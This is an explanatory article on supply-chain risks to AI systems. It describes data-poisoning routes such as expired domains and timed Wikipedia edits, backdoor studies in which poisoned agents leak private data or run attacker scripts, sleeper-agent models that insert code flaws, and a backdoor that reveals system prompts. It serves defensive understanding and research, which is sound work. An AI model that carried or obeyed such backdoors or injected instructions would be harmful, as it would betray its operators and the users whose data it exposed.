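# Supply-chain risks in AI systems: poisoned data, malicious adapters, corrupted retrieval corpora and misconfigured gateways

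## How one compromised component reaches the systems built on it

Few organisations make every part of the AI systems they run. A typical builder downloads a model another organisation trained, adjusts it with a dataset somebody else collected, connects it to documents and online services, and runs it all on open-source software. These parts, with the people and websites that pass them on, form the system's supply chain. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a part before the builder gets it, and the builder brings the damage into the system. A fault can also enter this way without an attacker, for instance when a supplier ships software with an unsafe default setting.

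A component is anything an AI system takes from outside, such as a dataset, model, document collection, tool or software package. Every system that uses a component, directly or through another component, is downstream of it. In *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) divide the supply chain of language models into artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), the platforms that host them, the toolchains for building and deploying them, and the finished applications. The literature they reviewed covers these unevenly, with 218 works on artifacts, 11 on platforms and 8 on toolchains, even though many projects depend on the same few platforms and tools.

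### A support assistant built from other people's parts

Calder Heating, a fictional company, sells boilers and thermostats and runs a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the answer is written by a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Calder's engineers built the assistant from six components they did not make.

- A base model. A laboratory produced it by training: software ran through a very large body of text, predicted each next fragment, and adjusted billions of numbers to make the errors smaller. Those numbers are the model's weights. They hold what the model has learned, but nobody can read its behaviour off them as a programmer reads source code. Calder downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.
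- A fine-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, so that it picks up a task or a manner of writing. Calder used a public collection of customer-service conversations.
- An adapter. A developer can also leave the base model's weights alone and train a small set of extra weights that sits on top of them, usually by a method called LoRA. Calder took an adapter that a stranger had trained for replies in German. It fits only the exact base model for which its maker trained it, and no installer checks the match.
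- A retrieval corpus, made up of manufacturers' manuals and posts from a public repair forum. When a question comes in, software searches this collection and places the closest passages in the model's input beside the question. That step is retrieval. It leaves the weights as they were, so a change in the documents can change the answers overnight.
- A tool. The model itself only produces text. In a tool call it writes a structured request, ordinary software carries the request out, and the result comes back as more text. Calder's assistant uses a courier firm's tool to look up deliveries and book returns.
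- A gateway. Calder runs the base model on its own server but sends difficult questions to a commercial provider. The provider recognises Calder by an API key, a secret string that accompanies each request, and anyone who gets hold of the string can use the service at Calder's expense. The gateway is the software that keeps the keys and routes the requests.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that malicious code in a popular gateway library would lie in the path of every request. Attackers compromised one such library, LiteLLM, in March 2026, and *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported another compromise that October.

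### How trust passes from one dependency to the next

Calder's engineers chose six suppliers, but they also rely, mostly without knowing it, on everyone those suppliers relied on. Security engineers call this transitive trust. If A installs B, and B's maker built it from C, then A has trusted C, even if no one at A has heard of C.

The chains of components behind AI systems are long. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces the ancestry of several models whose makers document their work unusually well. Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model, has 409 datasets, models and other artifacts upstream of it, some of them eight steps back. Nemotron-3-Super has 465. These counts are minimums because they include only documented artifacts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 open-source projects of the sort companies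 use in production. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages they need to run. Including those packages' own dependencies brings the total to 11,508.

How a compromise spreads depends on which component is affected. Poisoned text in a dataset affects the weights of a model trained on it. The effects of altered weights can carry over, perhaps in weaker form, when other people fine-tune the model, merge it with others, or train another model to imitate it. A malicious package runs on the machine of anyone who installs software that requires it. A false document in a retrieval corpus affects only the answers for which the search selects it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a single malicious entry in a shared catalogue of agent plugins can reach every deployment that automatically installs from the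 catalogue.

### Attacks at load time and at run time

In a load-time attack, opening or installing a component runs the attacker's code. On 17 November 2026, for example, an attacker published two altered releases of Microsoft's official agent-framework package, a toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that once a developer had installed either release, a program that stole passwords and access tokens ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the framework. The framework still worked as usual.

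A run-time attack acts through the model's behaviour while people use it. The Russian technology site iXBT reported a case in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). A security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had edited the chat template, the text that wraps every question before the model processes it. The model then opened each answer with a command for the user to run, which started a malicious program hidden at the end of the model file. A computer became infected only if the user ran the command, not from loading the model or chatting with it.

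Other run-time attacks are in the model's weights, as in the BadNets experiments of 2017, where an image classifier worked normally until a chosen pattern appeared in the picture. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, treats code that runs on loading and backdoors that a trigger activates as separate risks. The agencies recommend file formats that store only weights. These formats remove a common opening for load-time attacks but don't stop backdoors, because a backdoor consists of weights.

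Code that runs at load time can reach whatever the engineer's account can reach, which at Calder would include the API keys. A run-time attack can affect only what the model's output influences, which at Calder would be the repair advice customers follow or the address where the courier tool sends a return. It can also stay inactive through every test the engineers think to run.

### Upstream attackers and hostile users

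Much public discussion of AI security concerns people who type hostile things into a chatbot. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines jailbreaking as getting a model to violate its safety policies, and prompt injection as getting a model or application to treat the attacker's content as instructions. A customer who talks Calder's assistant into writing something offensive has jailbroken it. That customer is the attacker, the attack takes place in their own conversation, and Calder can respond by blocking the account.

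A supply-chain attacker works upstream, on something that Calder will later install or read in good faith, and may never visit Calder's website. The harm appears in conversations with honest customers, so request limits and bans on abusive users don't stop the attacker. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes one such scenario. A malicious developer takes a sound model, adds altered wrapper code and metadata, and uploads the bundle again to a public platform, where other developers download it as an official release. A check of the weights alone would pass because they are unchanged.

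An attack that arrives as text can be both a prompt injection and a supply-chain attack. If somebody plants instructions in a repair-forum post and Calder's software copies that post into the retrieval corpus, the technique is indirect prompt injection (the instructions arrive inside outside content) and the route is the supply chain. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, classifies the two separately and reserves the supply-chain label for attacks on components that a third party may have developed. But if a company relies on a document collection that outsiders can edit, the collection is such a component, and the questions to ask are who could change it and who would notice, as with any other component.

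Real faults often combine the two. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 100 GitHub security advisories for packages that language-model systems use. Supply-chain risk applied to 44% of the advisories, excessive permissions for the model to 20%, and prompt injection to 18%. More than one label applied to 37%. GitHub's advisories record faults in shared packages, so the 44% probably overstates the supply chain's share of AI security problems in general.

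### The chance that at least one component is bad

Suppose that each component has the same probability p of being compromised, and that the components fail independently of one another. One component is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Calder's six components become forty once the engineers include the packages they depend on. With n = 40 and p = 0.5%, the formula gives 1 − 0.995^40, or about an 18% chance that at least one component is compromised.

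The 0.5% is illustrative, and nobody has measured a figure that could replace it. Düzgün's scan found about 1.5 malicious repositories per million, which would lower the result for forty components to 0.006%. But he looked only for particular tricks in public model repositories, and developers don't pick repositories at random. Broader scans that also count unsafe file formats flag thousands of models. So p depends heavily on what counts as compromised, and the formula is more useful for showing how risk grows with n than for estimating anyone's actual risk.

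The assumption that components are compromised independently is the weaker one. If Calder's forty components are otherwise sound but all use the same logging package, which has a 0.5% chance of compromise, each component still carries a 0.5% risk. The chance that at least one is compromised falls from 18% to 0.5%, but if it happens, all forty are compromised at once. The expected number of compromised components is 0.2 in either case (n times p), so sharing the package makes compromise rarer but much larger. A more realistic mixture gives each component a 0.25% risk of its own and another 0.25% through the shared package. The chance of at least one compromise is then about 10%, and the chance of losing all forty together is 1 in 400. If the forty were independent, the chance of a total loss would be negligible.

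Other companies use the same package, so a compromise would affect all of them at once. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI projects share infrastructure, such as the prebuilt software images used for both training and deployment, and that an attacker who compromises one piece can affect data pipelines, training and live systems together without touching anything specific to AI.

Dependence can also raise the risk, because one compromise can cause the next. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a worm that appeared on 8 October 2026 in a package for Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents in isolation. The worm stole the credentials developers use to publish packages, looked up which other packages each victim could publish, and tried to release infected versions of them. An estimate of p made before such a worm spreads no longer holds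 for any package whose maintainers installed the first infected package.

### How far flagged models travel

A compromised model posted online harms nobody until someone uses it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) studies how often that happens. The researchers began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI's scanning database had flagged as of January 2026. The flags cover code that runs when a program loads the file, backdoors built into a model's architecture, and hidden code or unsafe operators that run while the model computes, which the database calls runtime threats. The researchers then searched GitHub for each flagged model's exact name, followed the Hugging Face tags that record which model was fine-tuned from which, and searched the code of Spaces, the small public applications that Hugging Face hosts.

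| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Starting points for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment classifier shows how the routes combine. The scanners had flagged it for code that could run when the model was loaded, yet it had more than 655,000 downloads. The researchers found its name in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and another 24 models are built from it. Only four of those models had switched to a safer file format.

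A mention of a model in code does not establish that the program ever loads the model or that anyone has exploited it, and Nguyen and colleagues present their counts as potential exposure. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny test file that Hugging Face itself maintains. The accuracy of the "flagged" label also depends on the scanners behind it. The counts could also be too low, because the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs.

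To examine actual use more closely, the team traced how each flagged name moved through the code in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. For the main frameworks, they found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model by a route relevant to its flaw. In 553 of them, the code lacked the matching safeguard or had switched it off. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 cases, and the developer had omitted or disabled an available one in 261. The remaining 20 involved the unsafe operations described above. This proportion applies only to the 554 places, not to the 21,313 mentions, but it is hard to attribute to a few careless programmers, because most of these developers wrote ordinary code and accepted the defaults.

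The team also found that none of the recurring patterns included a check of a file's hash or origin. Their method extracts the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a check that few projects perform. But it should have found any check common enough to protect the ecosystem.

Of the 419 models derived by fine-tuning, scanners had flagged 43, and many of the others had never been scanned. Code hidden in a parent model's file does not automatically pass to its descendants, because a developer who fine-tunes a model normally saves the result as a new file. The code threatens the machine on which the developer opened the parent. A backdoor in the parent's weights can pass to descendants, because the new file contains those weights. The study provides little evidence about that danger, since none of the models whose loading the team examined had been flagged for a backdoor, and the scanners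 do not look for poisoned training data.

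## Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison training data by writing web pages or supplying examples that somebody else trains a model on. The resulting model is an ordinary file of weights, with no hidden code for a scanner to find.

Poisoning means planting content in data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. Most faults in training data are unintentional. Calder's collection of customer-service conversations might come mainly from American shoppers, quote outdated return periods, or break off in mid-sentence. Bias, mistakes and poor quality of this kind tend to occur in many examples and affect many answers, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of revealing them. An attacker, however, usually wants a backdoor activated by a trigger (a word, pattern or situation) that no tester would think to try.

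Inspecting a finished model may not show whether someone planted a fault in it. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, spent several years looking for backdoors in trained models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans, such as a model's learned association between cows and the grass behind them. Nobody planted that shortcut, but an attacker who discovers it may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on entirely benign samples can weaken a model's safety training. So odd behaviour alone doesn't prove an attack, and the evidence for one has to come from the data and from whoever supplied it.

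An attacker's chance of success depends on which stage of training the data is for. Pre-training, the long first stage, produces the base model mostly from text on the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the developer, but their text will be a tiny part of the data and more training will follow. Fine-tuning uses thousands of examples instead of billions of pages. The attacker needs a way to supply some of those examples, perhaps as a contractor or as the publisher of a free dataset, but each planted example has more influence.

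### Two routes into a web-scale dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could have gotten bad data into a training set at the time. For years, researchers on poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could do this and studied the effects.

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions. The compilers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original websites. Some website owners later let their domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what users download from the addresses still listed in the dataset.

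At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. Across ten datasets, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, according to the paper's text, though its table gives slightly lower figures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day of its release $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. To see whether anyone still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

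Even smaller shares of poisoned data were enough to do harm. The team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. The model then mislabelled a chosen image in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject an innocent image as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The other route was through Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia published on the 1st and 20th of each month, rather than on the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, though about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour, and a snapshot taken before the reversion keeps the vandalised text permanently. The copying software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually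 to within half an hour. From the timing and reversion data, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would have ended up in the snapshot. Their estimates for the other languages they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing hashes of their images, which can be used to detect a swapped picture. Hashes don't protect the snapshot, because the planted text is already in the official copy. To protect it, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot to include trusted editors' corrections. They calculated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

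They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired domains, and found none. In one dataset a single domain had changed both owner and content, and the new owner was serving advertisements.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens (the fragments into which software cuts text) to poison a model trained on 260 billion.

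Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran each combination three times.

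Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 50 corresponds roughly to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

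The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the share:

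| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The team also checked the pattern on a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same training step.

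Fine-tuning followed the same rule. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones required. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result, above 80% at all three dataset sizes. For those runs the team fitted a formula in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

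attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to the formula, reaching 80% success on a dataset a hundred times larger takes only about a sixth more poisoned examples. The formula is more reliable for this trend than for the number of examples needed. Its printed constants give about 32 at n = 1,000, but the experiments needed at least 50.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) later reported a result in the same range. Its fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples included 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or about 90 examples, was enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time.

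### From gibberish to a dangerous backdoor

An attacker could take over a leading model with 250 web pages only if those pages got into its training set and the result also held for more harmful behaviour, in larger models and after later safety training.

The best evidence on harmful behaviour comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The attacker could alter only the pre-training text. The intended backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the script at any time.

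Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. Others stated the rule in passing in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. The technical prose worked better in most configurations, perhaps because it teaches the model a supposed fact it can apply in any setting, while the conversations teach a response tied to one format. The prose also has fewer features that a filter could look for.

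Hu and colleagues also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which has to reach the agent from outside, for example through a web page it reads. The other was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which occurs naturally on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the text poisoned in the prose style, the file path made the largest model produce the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the punctuation did so on 10.5%. The rate for a single attempt is lower. On prompts without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

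So poisoned pre-training data can cause behaviour far worse than gibberish. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, came to about 500,000 tokens, and the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. They kept the training set at one size, so their results don't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

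The two teams seem to disagree on safety training. Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching models further examples of answering German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through three later stages of clean training: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The file-path backdoor scored 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third stages.

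The difference probably comes from what the clean examples taught. Answering German questions in English trains the model directly against the German backdoor. The clean data used by Hu and colleagues doesn't seem to have contradicted the planted rule about file paths, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples against it. Clean training may remove a backdoor if it happens to cover the same behaviour, but it isn't a reliable defence.

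Nobody has published a test of the near-constant number above 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. All three models trained on the same text, however, so the larger ones also had fewer tokens per parameter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

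The weakest step in the inference is the assumption that an attacker could get the documents into the training data. Both teams added their poison after any filtering of the clean training text, so no quality filter could have rejected it. Such filters are designed to remove random tokens, though plausible technical prose would be more likely to pass. If 6.5% of well-timed Wikipedia edits survive, landing 250 would take roughly 3,850 edits, each visible as vandalism until somebody reverts it. Publishing 250 ordinary web pages is much easier, but nobody has a good measurement of how many would pass through a developer's crawling, deduplication and filtering. The danger is real enough for developers to plan for, but 250 shouldn't be read as the number of documents an attacker would have to publish to poison a current product.

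### Poisoned examples for agents

Fine-tuning data is a more direct way to attack a model, especially an agent. To teach a model to use tools or websites, developers collect traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Human demonstrations are costly, so developers often have a strong teacher model do the tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper student model on its traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when some of the traces are poisoned to plant a backdoor. The experiments used two sets of simulated tasks: τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. In most experiments, the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

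In the simplest case, the attacker contributes poisoned traces directly. The shop agent trained on 4,000 clean traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On WebArena, with 45,000 examples, the backdoor first appeared with 225 poisoned examples and worked 99.1% of the time with 454. The poisoned agents did their regular tasks about as well as clean ones, so a developer monitoring performance would not have noticed the backdoor. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion did so in nearly all of them.

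The choice of trigger also mattered. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like normal accessibility text reached 98.2%, while a random-looking string of similar length reached 8.4%. Attackers therefore do better with a trigger that blends in, which reviewers are also most likely to miss.

The attacker can also poison the training data without touching the dataset directly. Suppose Calder had a teacher model practise with the courier firm's tool, and the attacker controlled one of the tool's replies. A hidden instruction in the reply gets the teacher to leak a customer's details, the trace is recorded as a success, and the student learns from it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. Before fine-tuning on the contaminated traces, the hidden instruction worked on the student in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Afterwards, it worked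 in 100% and about 92%. The trigger in this case is the injected instruction itself, so the student has learned to obey an attack that it previously resisted in most tasks.

Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned model on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the shop agent's task success by about ten percentage points but left its attack success rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so it did not penalize the agent for leaking data along the way.

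The experiments assume that the attacker knows which tools the agent will have and that one of them can send data out. Restricting outbound connections would block this theft, but the researchers point out that a backdoor could still delete records or change permissions through approved tools.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All the poisoned data described so far contains something a careful reader could object to, even if only a strange command. Research since 2025 suggests that poisoned data can work without any such sign. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts the original finding by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, who told a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes favored cats in its answers too. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the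 usual method for making adapters. The effect was also awkward to use as an attack, because it almost vanished when the teacher and student came from different model families.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed that limit by replacing the numbers with ordinary questions and answers. They instructed a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered the questions in Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 prompts. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a second model detected even slight favour towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, with entries such as one that explains an API as "A software intermediary."

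Student models trained on this data began to name the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. The preference transferred between model families in nearly all combinations, but its strength varied widely. With Gemma-3 as the teacher and Reagan as the target, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers, while Gemma-4-12B did so in 6%. The team could also tie the preference to a password, so that it appeared only when the password was present.

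None of the 11 defences tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. One used a filtering model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what the target was. Another used a model to rewrite every answer. A third used a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison, which managed about 30% accuracy in a five-way choice where guessing would give 20%. Some of the answers that the informed filter removed hint that vocabulary carries the preference. For example, a list of party supplies mentions "bin liners", which the rewriting model changed to "trash bags". Yet the preference survived the rewriting, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

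Phantom Transfer has a serious practical limit, because its success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number. The main datasets were entirely poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the model learns something different in each attack. A trigger is rare, so clean data does little to counteract it, whereas a general preference competes with every clean example. An attacker therefore can't use Phantom Transfer by slipping a few pages into a web crawl, but can use it by publishing a complete fine-tuning dataset. Calder downloaded such a dataset from people it had never met.

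### What filters catch

Filtering training data works for some purposes. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dangerous biology from the pre-training data. The resulting models knew little about the subject, performed normally otherwise, and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. However, the filter could recognise the text by its topic, and poisoned data need not have a topic to recognise.

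Tests against poison have gone much worse:

- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns contributors who plant examples that make a model reveal other people's data. Several anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge searched a dataset in which about 2% of examples were poisoned. Most configurations found none of them. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale where 1 means that a filter catches all the poison and flags nothing else.
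- *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried an older idea, which is to discard the examples a model finds hardest to learn. Throwing away half of the training data removed 48% of the poison, about what a coin toss would have done.
- Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over their traces. On the directly poisoned data the best detection rate was 7.8%, from a model that also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench traces, because they contained addresses and card numbers.

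The one better result came from a safety model called AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the bad examples in the WebArena traces from the poisoned environment, with no false alarms. But more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would still have gone into training, and the backdoor had begun to appear with 225.

When an attack depends on a fixed number of examples, a filter mainly forces the attacker to plant more of them. If 250 poisoned documents have to get through and the filter removes 90%, the attacker must plant 2,500. That is hard for someone buying expired domains or timing edits to an encyclopedia, but much easier for a dataset supplier, who can add as many examples as they like and test them against common filters before publishing.

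## Backdoored models and malicious adapters

An attacker who trains and publishes a model chooses all the training data, so they don't have to get anything past another developer's filter. They can also edit the weights directly and keep testing until the result looks right. They then only need people to download the model.

A backdoored model behaves like an honestly trained model when the trigger is absent and does what the attacker chose when it is present. Researchers check that the model behaves normally without the trigger by measuring its scores on ordinary tasks and its false trigger rate, which is the share of trigger-free inputs that still set off the attacker's behaviour. They use the attack success rate to measure how often the trigger works.

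An ordinary defect doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody chose it. If Calder's assistant misreads boiler model numbers that contain a slash, the error has a pattern, but nobody planned it. An openly harmful model fails the first condition. A model trained to answer every dangerous question does so for everyone, so a tester with a short list of such questions will soon discover the problem. Li and colleagues call a change in safety behaviour that needs no trigger "safety alignment drift", and they note that a single attack can cause both drift and a backdoor.

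### The first backdoored networks

The two conditions come from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). Training an image classifier took weeks of computing at the time, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or adapted a network that someone else had trained. *BadNets* examined what a dishonest supplier could do if the customer specified the network's design and rejected any model that scored badly on the customer's own test images.

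The first experiments used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. On normal digits, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. When the pixel was present, they output the wrong digit the attacker had chosen more than 99.9% of the time.

The team then trained a detector on US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a sticky note. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit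 sign with 95% confidence.

In the last experiment, a user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the early layers, which detect visual features, and retrains the final layers on clean Swedish images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean signs, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from a US network without the backdoor. With the yellow square present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network still scored 70.2%. The researchers had found groups of neurons in the last of the early layers that became active only when the trigger was present, and the user's retraining left them in place. Multiplying those neurons' input weights by 20 before publishing the US network lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean ones to 68.3%.

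Because the user trained the final layers from scratch for new sign categories, the attacker could still cause errors but could no longer choose which ones.

### What a downstream user inherits

Someone who downloads a backdoored model gets the weights but not the training data or the trigger, which they would need to find the backdoor. Their test set won't contain the trigger except by chance, and the attacker has made sure that the model does well on ordinary tests. If the user adapts the model and publishes the result, the backdoor may reach people who have never heard of the original.

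### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning doesn't directly penalise a backdoor if none of the examples contains the trigger, so the backdoor disappears only if other changes to the model happen to disrupt it. In the experiments on poisoned data, clean training removed a backdoor when the training covered the same behaviour, but otherwise often left it intact.

The best-known test of safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Some of the models tested inserted security flaws into code when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year. They still did so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). In one configuration, the triggered model inserted slightly more flaws after this training, perhaps by chance or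 because it had become more capable. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. This may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately without removing the behaviour, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

Later experiments show that a backdoor can also survive in a weaker form. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so no particular word is needed. The researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, whenever an input reached the right length. They then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, and the attack success rate dropped to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68%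 for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so its accuracy would give a new owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. A 40% success rate may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one leak to learn the instructions.

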